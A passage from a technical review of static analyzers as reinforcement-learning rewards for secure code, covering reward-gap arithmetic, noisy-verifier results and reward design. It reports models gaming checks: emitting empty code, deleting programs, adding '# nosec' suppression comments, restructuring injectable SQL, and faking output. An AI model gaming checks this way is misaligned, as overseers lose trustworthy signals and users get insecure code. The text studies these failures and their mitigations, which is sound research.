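| Both tools flag the program | 30% | 76% | 6% |

The last column is the *false-positive rate*, the share of secure programs that the analyzer flags. It is calculated from the other two columns and the 39%. CodeQL missed two thirds of the vulnerable programs. Semgrep caught more of them but also flagged almost a third of the secure ones. Semgrep also flagged nearly every program that CodeQL correctly flagged, so counting a program as flagged when either tool reports it would raise recall only to about 58%.

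These figures are approximate. The paper also reports that 61% of CodeQL's verdicts and 65% of Semgrep's matched the reviewers', but the recall and precision above imply about 68% and 63%.

The paper plots its results for each CWE but doesn't give numerical rates. In the workshop abstract, Firouzi and Ghafari report low recall across several CWE categories and note that both tools often reported weaknesses other than the one the prompt targeted. The reviewers checked only the targeted CWE, so a program they labelled secure may contain another real weakness, and a correct finding about it may count here as a false positive. The true precision may therefore be higher.

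One flaw that both tools missed is in a redirect check that GPT-4o often proposed as secure. The check uses a regular expression to limit redirects to `example.com`, but an address like `https://example.com@evil.com` may still pass. The browser treats the part before the `@` as a username and goes to `evil.com`.

A second manual audit gave better results. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports a precision of 82% for CodeQL and 74% for Semgrep on model-generated projects. The reviewer checked whether the code behind each finding really violated the CWE that the finding named, so findings about unexpected weaknesses could count as correct. But an audit of findings leaves out the programs that the analyzer didn't flag, so it can't measure recall, and precision alone is not enough to judge a reward.

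### Three benchmarks with independent oracles

Lunghi and colleagues compared Semgrep and Bandit with three security oracles that use neither tool. They mainly wanted to see whether showing a model the tools' findings improves its code, but they first measured the findings on code that the models wrote unaided. They tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

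The three Python benchmarks differ in how well the analyzer's findings agree with real insecurity. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with security tests, and a program counts as insecure if it fails them. Many of the weaknesses the benchmark covers have no pattern that a rule could match. The researchers took 84 tasks from BaxBench that ask for a web backend in a single file, and a program counts as insecure if at least one exploit succeeds against the running server. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, and a program counts as insecure if GPT-5.1, a language model, finds a vulnerability that is exploitable in the context of the task.

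Lunghi and colleagues counted only programs that worked. They flagged a program if any of 225 Semgrep rules produced a finding or if Bandit reported one of at least medium severity. They ran the 14-billion-parameter model once and pooled three runs for the others.

| Benchmark | Model | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
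| | Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 81.0% |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 5.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 68.0% | 41.5% |
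| | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% |

Precision means little without the base rate, which is in the "Insecure" column. On SecEvalPlus, 83.3% of the smaller Qwen model's flagged programs were insecure, compared with 87.3% of all its working programs, so picking programs at random would have done slightly better. DeepSeek's flagged programs on BaxBench were also insecure slightly less often than its programs overall. DeepSeek had the largest improvement over the base rate on SecEvalPlus, 75.0% against 62.0%, based on 12 flagged programs.

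The high recall on *RiskyPy* comes from how its designers chose the tasks. Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini solve each candidate prompt and ran Bandit and Semgrep on the result. If neither tool reported anything, they reworded the prompt to encourage riskier choices, and they dropped it if three rewordings in a row still produced no findings. So recall on *RiskyPy* is recall on weaknesses that these tools are known to report. In the published version of 101 prompts, four CWEs account for 61% of the findings. Missing authorization (CWE-862) and cross-site request forgery (CWE-352), in which another website makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request, never appear.

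### The reward gap

The useful number for training is the *reward gap*, the expected reward of a secure program minus that of an insecure one. Suppose that a clean verdict earns 1 and a flag earns 0. Let $R$ be the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate. A secure program earns 1 unless it draws a false positive, so its expected reward is $1 - F$. An insecure program earns 1 only if the analyzer misses it, so its expected reward is $1 - R$. Then

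$$J = (1 - F) - (1 - R) = R - F$$

This quantity is Youden's index, $J$. It is 1 for a perfect analyzer and 0 for one that flags secure and insecure programs equally often. If it is negative, insecure programs receive a higher reward on average than secure ones.

Lunghi and colleagues do not report this gap, but it follows from their percentages. The table below is arithmetic from their DeepSeek rows:

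| Benchmark | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged | Reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RiskyPy | 90 of 96 (93.8%) | 99 of 115 (86.1%) | 0.08 |
| SecEvalPlus | 9 of 215 (4.2%) | 3 of 132 (2.3%) | 0.02 |
| BaxBench | 22 of 68 (32.4%) | 35 of 98 (35.7%) | −0.03 |

The gap is small on RiskyPy because the analyzers flag nearly everything, and small on SecEvalPlus because they flag almost nothing. On BaxBench, the specification requires the server to listen on `0.0.0.0` so that tests can reach it from outside its container, and a Semgrep rule flags this. The benchmark's most frequent finding therefore has little to do with whether an exploit works.

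None of these gaps is distinguishable from zero. The 95% margins are about ±0.08 on RiskyPy, ±0.04 on SecEvalPlus and ±0.15 on BaxBench, and the real uncertainty is larger because the three runs repeat the same tasks. The Qwen models do no better on SecEvalPlus, with gaps of −0.02 and 0.00, but both have a gap of about 0.10 on RiskyPy.

Precision exceeds the base rate exactly when the gap is positive. If $\pi$ is the share of programs that are insecure and $q$ is the share that the analyzer flags, then

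$$\text{precision} - \pi = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q}\,J$$

Unlike precision, the gap does not depend directly on the base rate. In the invented example from the first section, precision fell from 80% to 40% as the model improved, but the gap stayed at 0.5 (60% minus 10%).

Other measurements give somewhat larger gaps. Firouzi and Ghafari's hand-checked programs imply gaps of about 0.23 for CodeQL, 0.22 for Semgrep, and 0.24 when both tools must flag a program. Rahman and colleagues reported detection rates of 15% for insecure programs and 12% for secure ones, which imply a gap of 0.03. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested CodeQL and Meta's Insecure Code Detector on a dataset that pairs a safe and an unsafe answer to each question. CodeQL was right 50.2% of the time and Meta's tool 60.9%. If half the programs are insecure,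 the gap is twice the accuracy minus one, which gives 0.00 for CodeQL and 0.22 for Meta's tool. A small language model fine-tuned as a judge was right 95.5% of the time, which gives 0.91.

### How far to trust the oracles

The RiskyPy gap depends on GPT-5.1's labels. Lunghi and colleagues checked those labels against two software engineers, with eight and seven years of experience, who each labelled the same 50 programs. The engineers agreed with each other on only 33 programs (66%, kappa 0.36). They differed mainly in strictness, since one considered 30 programs secure and the other 17. The base rate of insecurity in this sample is therefore 40% or 66%, depending on the engineer. Given that range, we can conclude very little from a precision of 47.6% against a base rate of 45.5%. GPT-5.1 agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, and it matched both on 28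 of the 33 where they agreed with each other.

Mistakes by the oracle usually shrink the measured gap. Let $a$ be the share of programs the oracle labels insecure that are insecure, and $b$ the share it labels secure that are secure. If the oracle's mistakes are unrelated to the analyzer's, the measured gap equals the true gap times $a + b - 1$. With both shares at 85%, the factor is 0.7, and the true gap on RiskyPy would be about 0.11 instead of the measured 0.08. But a language-model oracle may well flag the same calls that the analyzer's rules match, such as any use of `pickle`. The two would then make the same mistakes, and the measured gap would be too large.

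SecEvalPlus and BaxBench judge security with tests and exploits, which are more objective but incomplete. A program counts as secure if none of the attempted attacks works, so some of the false positives in the table may be correct findings. The scoring also overstates the analyzers' accuracy, because a flagged program counts as a correct detection if it is insecure for any reason. For example, a warning about the server's address counts as correct if the same program contains an SQL injection.

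### What a gap near zero does to training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves when the check behind the reward is sometimes wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a bad answer to a prompt. In the simplest version of their model, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of the gap decides the direction. A positive gap makes bad answers rarer and a negative gap makes them more common. At zero, training drifts.

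One experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with unit-test verdicts flipped at random. The tests checked the code's correctness, not its security. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| Reward gap | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | Solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
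| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The collapse in the last row is a warning for anyone whose analyzer has a slightly negative gap, although part of it may have happened because the model started to write answers that exceeded the length limit, which earned zero regardless of quality.

By this model, a gap of 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect check. Extending that rule to RiskyPy's gap of 0.08 gives about 13 times as many. To see why training would be so slow, consider a prompt with four secure and four insecure rollouts, and suppose the RiskyPy rates hold within that prompt. The analyzer flags all eight about 42% of the time, and the group then gives no signal. If the analyzer passes exactly one program, GRPO gives it a large positive advantage, but there is a 29% chance that it is insecure.

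More training steps do not always make up for a small gap. Many training setups include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. If the penalty is strong, the improvement at that point is proportional to the gap, so a weak analyzer leaves the policy close to where it started.

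The two rows with a gap of 0.3 suggest that false negatives (bad answers the analyzer misses) do more harm than false positives (good answers it rejects). Papers on training with automatic checks use these terms the other way round, so there a "false positive" is a bad answer that earns a reward. The evidence that missing bad answers does more harm is thin. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar sweep over both error rates, mostly from a single random seed, and warns that the differences between mirrored settings do not establish a general preference.

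### Pooled gaps hide the rules that work

The gaps above average over all prompts and all rules, and such an average can be badly misleading. Here is an invented example with 100 programs for each of three kinds of prompt:

| Prompts | Insecure, flagged | Secure, flagged | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database lookups | 48 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 0.75 |
| Web servers that must listen on `0.0.0.0` | 9 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 0.00 |
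| Pages that need an authorization check | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 0.00 |
| All together | 57 of 130 | 83 of 170 | −0.05 |

The pooled gap is negative even though no kind of prompt has a negative gap by itself, because the server prompts produce mostly secure programs and 81 of the 83 false positives. The SQL rule is excellent, but a trainer who saw only the pooled result in the last row would discard an analyzer that could teach the model to stop writing injections. The right response is to drop the server rule and keep the SQL rule.

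Pooling rollouts across prompts can also make a useless reward look good. Suppose every rollout for one prompt is insecure and flagged, while every rollout for another is secure and unflagged. The pooled gap is 1, but GRPO learns nothing from either prompt because it compares rollouts only within a prompt. The relevant gap for GRPO is the one among rollouts for the same prompt.

The real data probably contain effects like these. When Lunghi and colleagues ran the analyzer during generation, only 11 of the 225 Semgrep rules interrupted a model, and only six did so ten or more times for any one model. Most verdicts therefore come from a few rules, which differ in quality. DeepSeek often produced a secure program after acting on the finding about `eval`, but never after acting on the one about the server address.

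Measuring the gap for one rule means counting a program as flagged only if that rule matched, and as insecure only if it has the weakness the rule is meant to detect, then repeating this for each kind of prompt. With 200 insecure and 200 secure programs, the 95% margin of error on a gap is at most ±0.10. Labelling that many programs for each rule is a lot of work, which is another reason to start with the few rules that produce most of the findings.

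### Random and systematic error

Rad and colleagues assume in their calculations that errors occur at random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish two kinds of error. A *random* error does not depend on the prompt or the answer, except on whether the answer is right. A *systematic* error depends on what the prompt or the answer contains, such as a particular word or format. They name static analyzers among the checkers that tend to make systematic errors. This is clear from how the tools work, since the same version with the same rules always gives the same verdict on the same program.

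The difference shows up with the user lookup from the first section. Suppose that 30% of the policy's programs build the SQL string inside the call to `execute`, 20% build it on an earlier line as `find_user` does, and 50% pass the value separately. Bandit with a medium-confidence filter flags the first form and passes the second. Its recall is 60%, it flags nothing secure, and the gap is 0.6. Compare it with an imaginary analyzer that also has 60% recall but misses injections at random:

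| Form of the program | Reward with Bandit's filter | Average reward with random misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| String built inside the call | 0 | 0.4 |
| String built on an earlier line | 1 | 0.4 |
| Value passed separately | 1 | 1 |

With random misses, the secure form earns the most on average, and training should gradually favour it over both injections. With Bandit's filter, the injection on the earlier line earns as much as the repair, so training removes the other injection but does not favour the repair over the one that remains. If the remaining two forms keep their old proportions, 29% of the programs are still injectable, the analyzer flags none of them, and both its recall and the gap fall to zero. Measuring error rates before training would not have distinguished the two analyzers, because their rates were the same.

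Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems, where a program can check every answer exactly. They trained two small models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and planted errors in the checker. When the checker rejected correct answers, either at random or because they used a certain piece of formatting, the models learned more slowly but reached about the same level. In the formatting case, they stopped using the formatting. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50 and progress stalled.

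The worst result came from a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, against 85.6% after training with a correct checker. Few answers contained the word before training, so the planted error was rare and the gap would have looked excellent. A positive gap is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A trainer also needs to know whether some easily written kind of insecure program always passes.

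A systematic false positive is often less harmful, because the policy can write the safe program another way. It becomes a problem when there is no acceptable alternative, as with the server address that BaxBench requires.

Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which random flips reduced accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points with a fixed training length and a KL penalty. They also cite one in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped (a gap of 0.4). Nearly all the training studies in the survey use Qwen models, and most concern mathematics, so the thresholds may not carry over to security.

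One recommendation is to report both error rates, or the gap with an interval, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. For a static analyzer, the end-of-training measurement needs fresh labels, including labels for programs the analyzer reports as clean, because any insecure form the policy has come to rely on will be among them.

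## Turning findings into a reward

An analyzer returns a list of findings, but PPO and GRPO need a single number for each rollout. The simplest conversion is the reward used so far, which is 1 for a clean verdict and 0 for a flag. A trainer also has to combine this reward with a measure of whether the program works, because a security reward alone can teach a model to write programs that do nothing.

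### Counting and weighting findings

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes REAL, a framework that trains code models with program analysis and unit tests. Its security reward is binary, and a program receives it only if the analysis finds nothing. A program with one injection vulnerability therefore gets the same reward as a program with five, so a policy that learns to avoid four of the five gets no credit.

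Subtracting a point for every finding gives that credit, but one program with many findings can distort the advantages of the whole group. Suppose five of eight rollouts are clean, two have one SQL injection each, and one long program has 12 findings. The mean reward is −1.75 and the standard deviation is about 3.9. GRPO gives the clean programs an advantage of +0.45 and the two programs with one injection +0.19, so the update makes those injections more probable. With a binary verdict, their advantage would be −1.29.

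A capped count is a reasonable compromise. The reward starts at 1 and falls by a third for each distinct rule that matches, down to a minimum of zero. If the long program breaks at least three rules, the programs with one injection now get −0.38. Counting rules instead of findings also helps when every rollout makes the same mistake. The eight Flask programs from earlier all ran in debug mode, and three also had an SQL injection. The binary verdict gives all eight zero, whereas the capped count gives 2/3 to five and 1/3 to the three with the injection. Dividing the count by the program's length would be a mistake, because the policy could raise its reward by adding harmless lines.

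Weights let some findings cost more than others. If $K$ is the set of rules that matched, and rule $k$ has a severity weight $s_k$ and a confidence weight $c_k$, the security reward could be

$$r_{\text{sec}} = 1 - \min\Big(1, \sum_{k \in K} s_k c_k\Big)$$

With GRPO, severity weights make a difference only when different weaknesses appear in the same group or when the reward also includes test results. If SQL injection is the only weakness the analyzer reports in a group, and security is the only term in the reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

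Weighting findings by the analyzer's own confidence labels can reward changes that don't fix the flaw. Suppose an SQL injection finding reduces the reward by 0.5 at medium confidence and by 0.25 at low confidence. Bandit lowers its confidence when the query string is built outside the call to `execute`, so the policy can raise its reward from 0.5 to 0.75 by moving the string up two lines, without removing the injection. The rule's measured precision is a safer weight because it doesn't depend on how the program expresses the flaw.

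### All rules or only the targeted weakness

Security prompts often target one CWE, so the reward could ignore findings about any other. SecCoderX, the training framework in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026), does this with a fine-tuned language model of 8 billion parameters instead of an analyzer. The model receives the program and the CWE that the prompt targets, and predicts whether that weakness is present. Averaged over four benchmarks, its precision was 59.4% with the CWE and 54.0% without it, and its recall was 81.2% with the CWE and 78.8% without it.

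Wu and colleagues chose a learned judge because, they argue, analyzers cover a fixed set of CWEs and languages, run slowly and often need code that compiles. The last argument is weaker now that CodeQL can analyze C and C++ without a build. In their comparison, the judge was faster and more accurate than the static analyzers, but it was still not very accurate. If half the benchmark programs are vulnerable, its average reward gap would be about 0.22. This is close to the 0.23 implied for CodeQL by Firouzi and Ghafari's hand-checked programs, although the two figures come from different code.

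With an analyzer, the equivalent is to count only findings whose rule is tagged with the target CWE or a close relative in the CWE tree. A false alarm about a server address then no longer affects the reward for a prompt about SQL. But a program that avoids SQL injection and then calls `eval` on user input still gets the full reward. Yao and colleagues criticize earlier work for assuming that a task has only one kind of vulnerability. One compromise is to give the target CWE full weight and add a few rules with high measured precision for other weaknesses.

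### A weighted sum or a gate

Unit tests, which run a program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers, are the usual measure of whether code works. A reward can add the two measures or require both. REAL adds them:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

Here $r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if REAL's detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{function}}$ is the share of unit tests that pass. In REAL's overview, the two rewards are averaged, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$. If the program doesn't run because of a syntax error or a crash, the reward is −1. A gate instead gives 1 if the analyzer's verdict is clean and all tests pass, and 0 otherwise.

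Take four answers to the user lookup. One passes the username separately and works. The next is `find_user`, which works but allows an injection. Another passes the username separately but searches the email column, so it never finds anyone and fails every test. The last has a missing bracket. If these four form a GRPO group, their rewards and advantages are:

| Program | Sum | Advantage | Gate | Advantage |
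| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure and correct | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Vulnerable but correct | 0.5 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Clean but wrong | 0.5 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Not runnable | −1 | −1.67 | 0 | −0.58 |

The sum gives `find_user` and the useless lookup the same reward. The broken program lowers the mean reward to 0.25, so both get a positive advantage, and the update makes the injection more probable. This should stop once the policy rarely writes code that doesn't run, but by then it may have become more likely to write the injection.

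Changing $\alpha$ only changes which half-success the reward favours. At $\alpha = 0.3$, `find_user` earns 0.7 and the useless lookup 0.3, so a group that contains only these two kinds of program trains the model to write code open to injection. At $\alpha = 0.7$, it trains the model to write safe programs that don't work. With partial credit for tests, a useless program can outscore a working one even under equal weights. A function that always returns `None` passes any test that looks up a user who doesn't exist. If one test in four does this, the function earns 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, while `find_user` earns 0.5 for passing all four.

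The gate avoids these rankings but gives less signal. Before training, Yao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model wrote a program that passed both checks on 11% of one benchmark's tasks, and their smallest model did so on 3.7%. If every prompt had those rates, 61% of groups of eight would contain both passing and failing programs for the larger model, and 26% would for the smaller one. The real shares would be lower because some prompts are much harder than others. The gate also penalizes false alarms more than the sum does. Semgrep flagged 32% of the secure programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's sample. With a gate, each of those would earn the same as a program that doesn't work, while the sum would give it half the reward.

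The gate is probably the better choice for a policy that already solves most tasks. A weaker policy needs some credit for partial success, at least early in training. In that case, the trainer should check which kinds of bad program the reward formula scores higher than others.

### Code that does not parse, and comments that silence the analyzer

Sijwali and Saha's reward gives a weight of 0.6 to working code and 0.4 to Bandit's score. Its weakness is that a program can earn the security term even if it doesn't parse or work. The score for working code rises in stages: 0.2 if the program parses, 0.4 if it runs without an error, 0.6 if it prints anything, and up to 1.0 as it passes tests. They added the stages because a plain test score gave their small model almost nothing to learn from. About a quarter of the failures in their benchmark runs were programs that printed nothing, and a plain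 test score gave these the same zero as a syntax error.

If the security term applies to every program, the formula gives these totals:

| Program | Working-code score | Security score | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solves the problem, no findings | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Only the line `print(0)`, passes no tests | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Solves the problem, worst security score | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
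| Does not parse | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Runs and prints, passes no tests, worst security score | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.36 |

A one-line program that prints zero scores higher than a correct program with serious findings, and code with a syntax error scores higher than a program that at least runs. Making the security term conditional on passing a test would remove both problems but make the signal sparser. REAL gives −1 to code that doesn't run, which solves only the syntax problem.

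Programmers can also tell an analyzer to ignore a line. Bandit skips a line that has the comment `# nosec`, and Semgrep does the same for `# nosemgrep`. The comments are meant for false alarms that someone has reviewed. They appear in public code, so a model has probably seen them before any security training. If the script that computes the reward honours them, this line gets a clean verdict:

```python
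cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '" + username + "'")  # nosec
```

Bandit's `--ignore-nosec` and Semgrep's `--disable-nosem` options make the tools disregard suppression comments. Another option is to remove all comments before scoring, preferably with the language's own tokenizer, since a simple search for `#` would also cut strings that contain that character. A policy that writes whole projects could exclude files through a configuration file such as `.semgrepignore`, so the scoring script should delete the policy's configuration and use its own.

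Removing suppression comments prevents the policy from gaining reward by writing them, but doesn't penalize it for doing so. If users of the finished model run the same analyzers with default settings, the comments would hide real findings from those users. Counting each suppression comment as a finding would add a penalty.

### How REAL was built and what it achieved

Yao and colleagues wrote their own detector because they found CodeQL unexpectedly ineffective on their intended benchmark, although they give no figures. The detector covers 18 CWEs and works mostly by following data from sources to sinks. For SQL injection, it first rewrites the program into static single assignment form, which assigns each variable exactly once, so each use of a variable traces back to one assignment. It then searches the control flow graph for a path from user input to a database call that doesn't pass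 through a sanitizer. The analysis respects the order of statements but doesn't distinguish between calls to the same function, which Yao and colleagues consider sufficient for short, self-contained programs.

Yao and colleagues deliberately accepted more false alarms to catch more flaws. When it is unclear whether something is a sanitizer, their detector tends to treat it as if it isn't. They reason that training will push the model toward programs that are easy to analyze. This is plausible for SQL queries, where a safe program can take a simple form, but less so for some other weaknesses on their list, such as missing authorization (CWE-862), where the code often contains nothing for the detector to trace. They explain the method in detail only for SQL injection and don't report the detector's precision or recall, so its reward gap is unknown.

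REAL uses PPO with a small KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Of the two security benchmarks, SecCodePLT+ has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks across many weaknesses. SafeSQL has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks about database queries, which GPT-4.1 developed from hand-written examples. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model, as percentages of test tasks. "Tests" means that the program passes all functional tests, "Detector" means that REAL's detector finds nothing, and "Both" means that the same program meets both conditions.

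| Training | SecCodePLT+: Tests | Detector | Both | SafeSQL: Tests | Detector | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.9 | 39.0 | 11.0 | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 |
| Supervised, on safe solutions | 86.6 | 51.2 | 46.3 | 81.2 | 89.4 | 72.9 |
| PPO, functional tests only | 78.0 | 34.8 | 28.7 | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| PPO, detector only | 34.1 | 83.5 | 28.7 | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 |
| PPO, safety unit tests in place of the detector | 63.4 | 47.0 | 31.7 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 76.5 |
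| REAL | 75.6 | 82.9 | 61.6 | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 |

On SecCodePLT+, the share of tasks that pass both checks rises from 11.0% to 61.6%. Supervised training on known safe solutions produces more working programs but far fewer that satisfy the detector. At 0.5 billion parameters, supervised training scores slightly higher on the combined measure (45.7% against 39.6%), which Yao and colleagues attribute to the model's limited capacity.

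The row for functional tests only is the best reason to include a security term. On SafeSQL, the model passed the detector on 88.2% of tasks before training and on 5.9% after training on functional tests alone. The two smaller models also ended below 9%. Functional tests use ordinary inputs, on which a query built by concatenating strings works as well as a safe one, so the reward did not discourage unsafe queries. Since the detector errs toward false alarms, some of the flagged programs may be safe, but false alarms probably don't explain most of a drop this large.

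Combining the two rewards lowers performance only slightly on either measure. REAL's model passes the functional tests on 75.6% of SecCodePLT+ tasks, compared with 78.0% for the model trained on tests alone, and it satisfies the detector almost as often as the model trained on the detector alone. On SafeSQL, the detector's reward reached its maximum early in training, and the test reward kept rising after that. In one example, the smallest model first wrote an injectable query that also combined two price conditions with AND where the task required OR. It then fixed the injection by passing the values separately but kept the AND, and finally wrote the correct query.

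The comparison with safety unit tests is weaker than it looks because the detector that scored the finished models' security was also part of REAL's reward. The other model was trained with safety unit tests in place of the detector. These tests check a program's behaviour on security-related inputs. A model that learned to pass them with code the detector rejects would score badly, however secure that code was. Reporting how often both models pass the safety tests would have made the comparison fairer. The functional scores don't have this problem, and on those REAL leads by 12 points on SecCodePLT+ and by one task on SafeSQL.

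Yao and colleagues also applied the method to maintainability, replacing the security detector with MyPy, which checks Python's type annotations. On a set of programming puzzles, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed both the tests and MyPy rose from 10.8% to 62.0%.

### Why empty code earns a clean verdict

Most analyzer rules match dangerous code, so an empty file gets a clean verdict. So does a file of comments, a function whose body is `pass`, or a plain English explanation with no code. For a policy that often writes injection vulnerabilities, the easiest way to raise its security reward is to leave out the program.

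In early experiments, Yao and colleagues used a security reward alone, and their model produced empty code or comments. In *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, Naik, Xie and colleagues trained a model to repair insecure programs, and it learned to delete them. Liu and colleagues saw the same tendency, so a response in their setup could earn the full reward only if it contained code, and a refusal without code earned 0.8.

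The reward formulas differ in how they treat an empty answer and a working program with a vulnerability. The table assumes that the empty answer passes no tests:

| Reward | Empty answer | Working but vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean verdict only | 1 | 0 |
| Equal-weight sum with tests | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same sum, with −1 for code that fails to run | −1 or 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues | −3 | 2 |
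| Naik and colleagues, first repair reward | −1 if the answer has no code | 0 |

REAL's penalty for an empty Python file depends on the tests, because the file itself runs without an error. If the tests call a function by name, the call crashes and the file gets −1. If they only compare printed output, the file may count as a program that ran and gave the wrong answer. Anyone who adopts this formula should score an empty file and a file of comments before training starts.

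Wu and colleagues had no tests for their 24,000 synthetic prompts, so they compared each rollout with a reference program that the untrained model had written for the same prompt. Their reward is

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\, (1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

The security term $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the judge finds the program secure and 0 otherwise. The length term $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the reference, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 outside those limits. The similarity term $r_{\text{ast}}$ measures how similar the two programs' syntax trees are, from 0 to 1, and the formatting term $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for correct formatting. The reward is 7.6 for a secure program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8, 2 for a vulnerable program of normal length, and −3 for an empty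 program.

The product acts as a soft gate, because a secure program gets a high reward only if it also resembles the reference. But resemblance is a poor measure of whether a program works. The untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passes only about 60% of the functional tests on one of the paper's benchmarks, so many references are wrong. A secure rewrite that is 40% shorter than the reference, with a similarity of 0.5, gets a reward of 1.0, less than the vulnerable original. Replacing a hand-written escaping routine with a library call could easily shorten a program that much, though the repaired user lookup is about as long as `find_user`.

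Averaged over two security benchmarks, training raised the share of secure programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 47.6% to 54.0%, while the functional score fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. Wu and colleagues also trained versions without individual reward terms. Removing the length term lowered security by 5.7 points, almost as much as removing the judge (6.0 points). Removing the similarity term lowered the functional score by 5.6 points but raised security by 2.0, and the combined measure, which credits secure programs in proportion to how well they work, rose by half a point. The evidence is therefore better for the length term than for the similarity term.

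### Rewarding repairs

Naik and colleagues, who competed in the 2025 Amazon Nova AI Challenge as Carnegie Mellon University's team Purpl3pwn3rs, trained a model to repair code written by another model. The repair model receives a complete program and returns a new version, and its reward depends on CodeGuru's verdict on that version. Cheating is easier to detect in this setup because the trainer can compare the new version with the original, even when the prompt has no tests.

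The first reward was +1 for a repair that CodeGuru passed, 0 for one it still flagged, and −1 for an answer with no code. The model began deleting code in response, so the team multiplied the reward for a passing repair by its textual similarity to a known good repair. This stopped the deletions, but learning stalled because a flaw usually has several valid repairs and the reward favoured only one.

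They then replaced the similarity with a score from a language model, which rated each repair from 1 to 5 on how thorough it was and how well it preserved the program's function. A clean repair rated 5 gets a reward of 1, one rated 4 gets 0.9, and one rated 1 gets 0. The policy now wrote real repairs, but they grew longer, apparently because thorough repairs scored higher, and some hit the length limit before finishing. So the team added a term that reduces the reward for a clean repair when the policy's written reasoning is long, and another that cuts the reward to a tenth when the final code reaches 800 tokens.

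The table shows the share of programs from the competition's logs that passed CodeGuru's checks after repair. "Adversarial data" means training examples from another model, which the team had trained to write flaws the repair model couldn't fix.

| Reward and data | Repaired | Mean length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to a known repair | 58.5% | 522 |
| Judge | 82.0% | 1,122 |
| Judge, reasoning-length term | 88.0% | 948 |
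| The same, with adversarial data | 95.3% | 1,046 |
| The same, with code-length term | 86.8% | 754 |
| The same, trained for 1,800 steps instead of 1,000 | 96.3% | 739 |

CodeGuru supplied both the training reward and these scores, so the table measures how well the model learned to pass CodeGuru's checks. It doesn't show that the programs are secure or still work. The team also tested ordinary coding problems, and the share solved didn't change. But such problems seldom contain a vulnerability, so this mainly shows that the model leaves good code alone. Running a second model also roughly doubles the response time.

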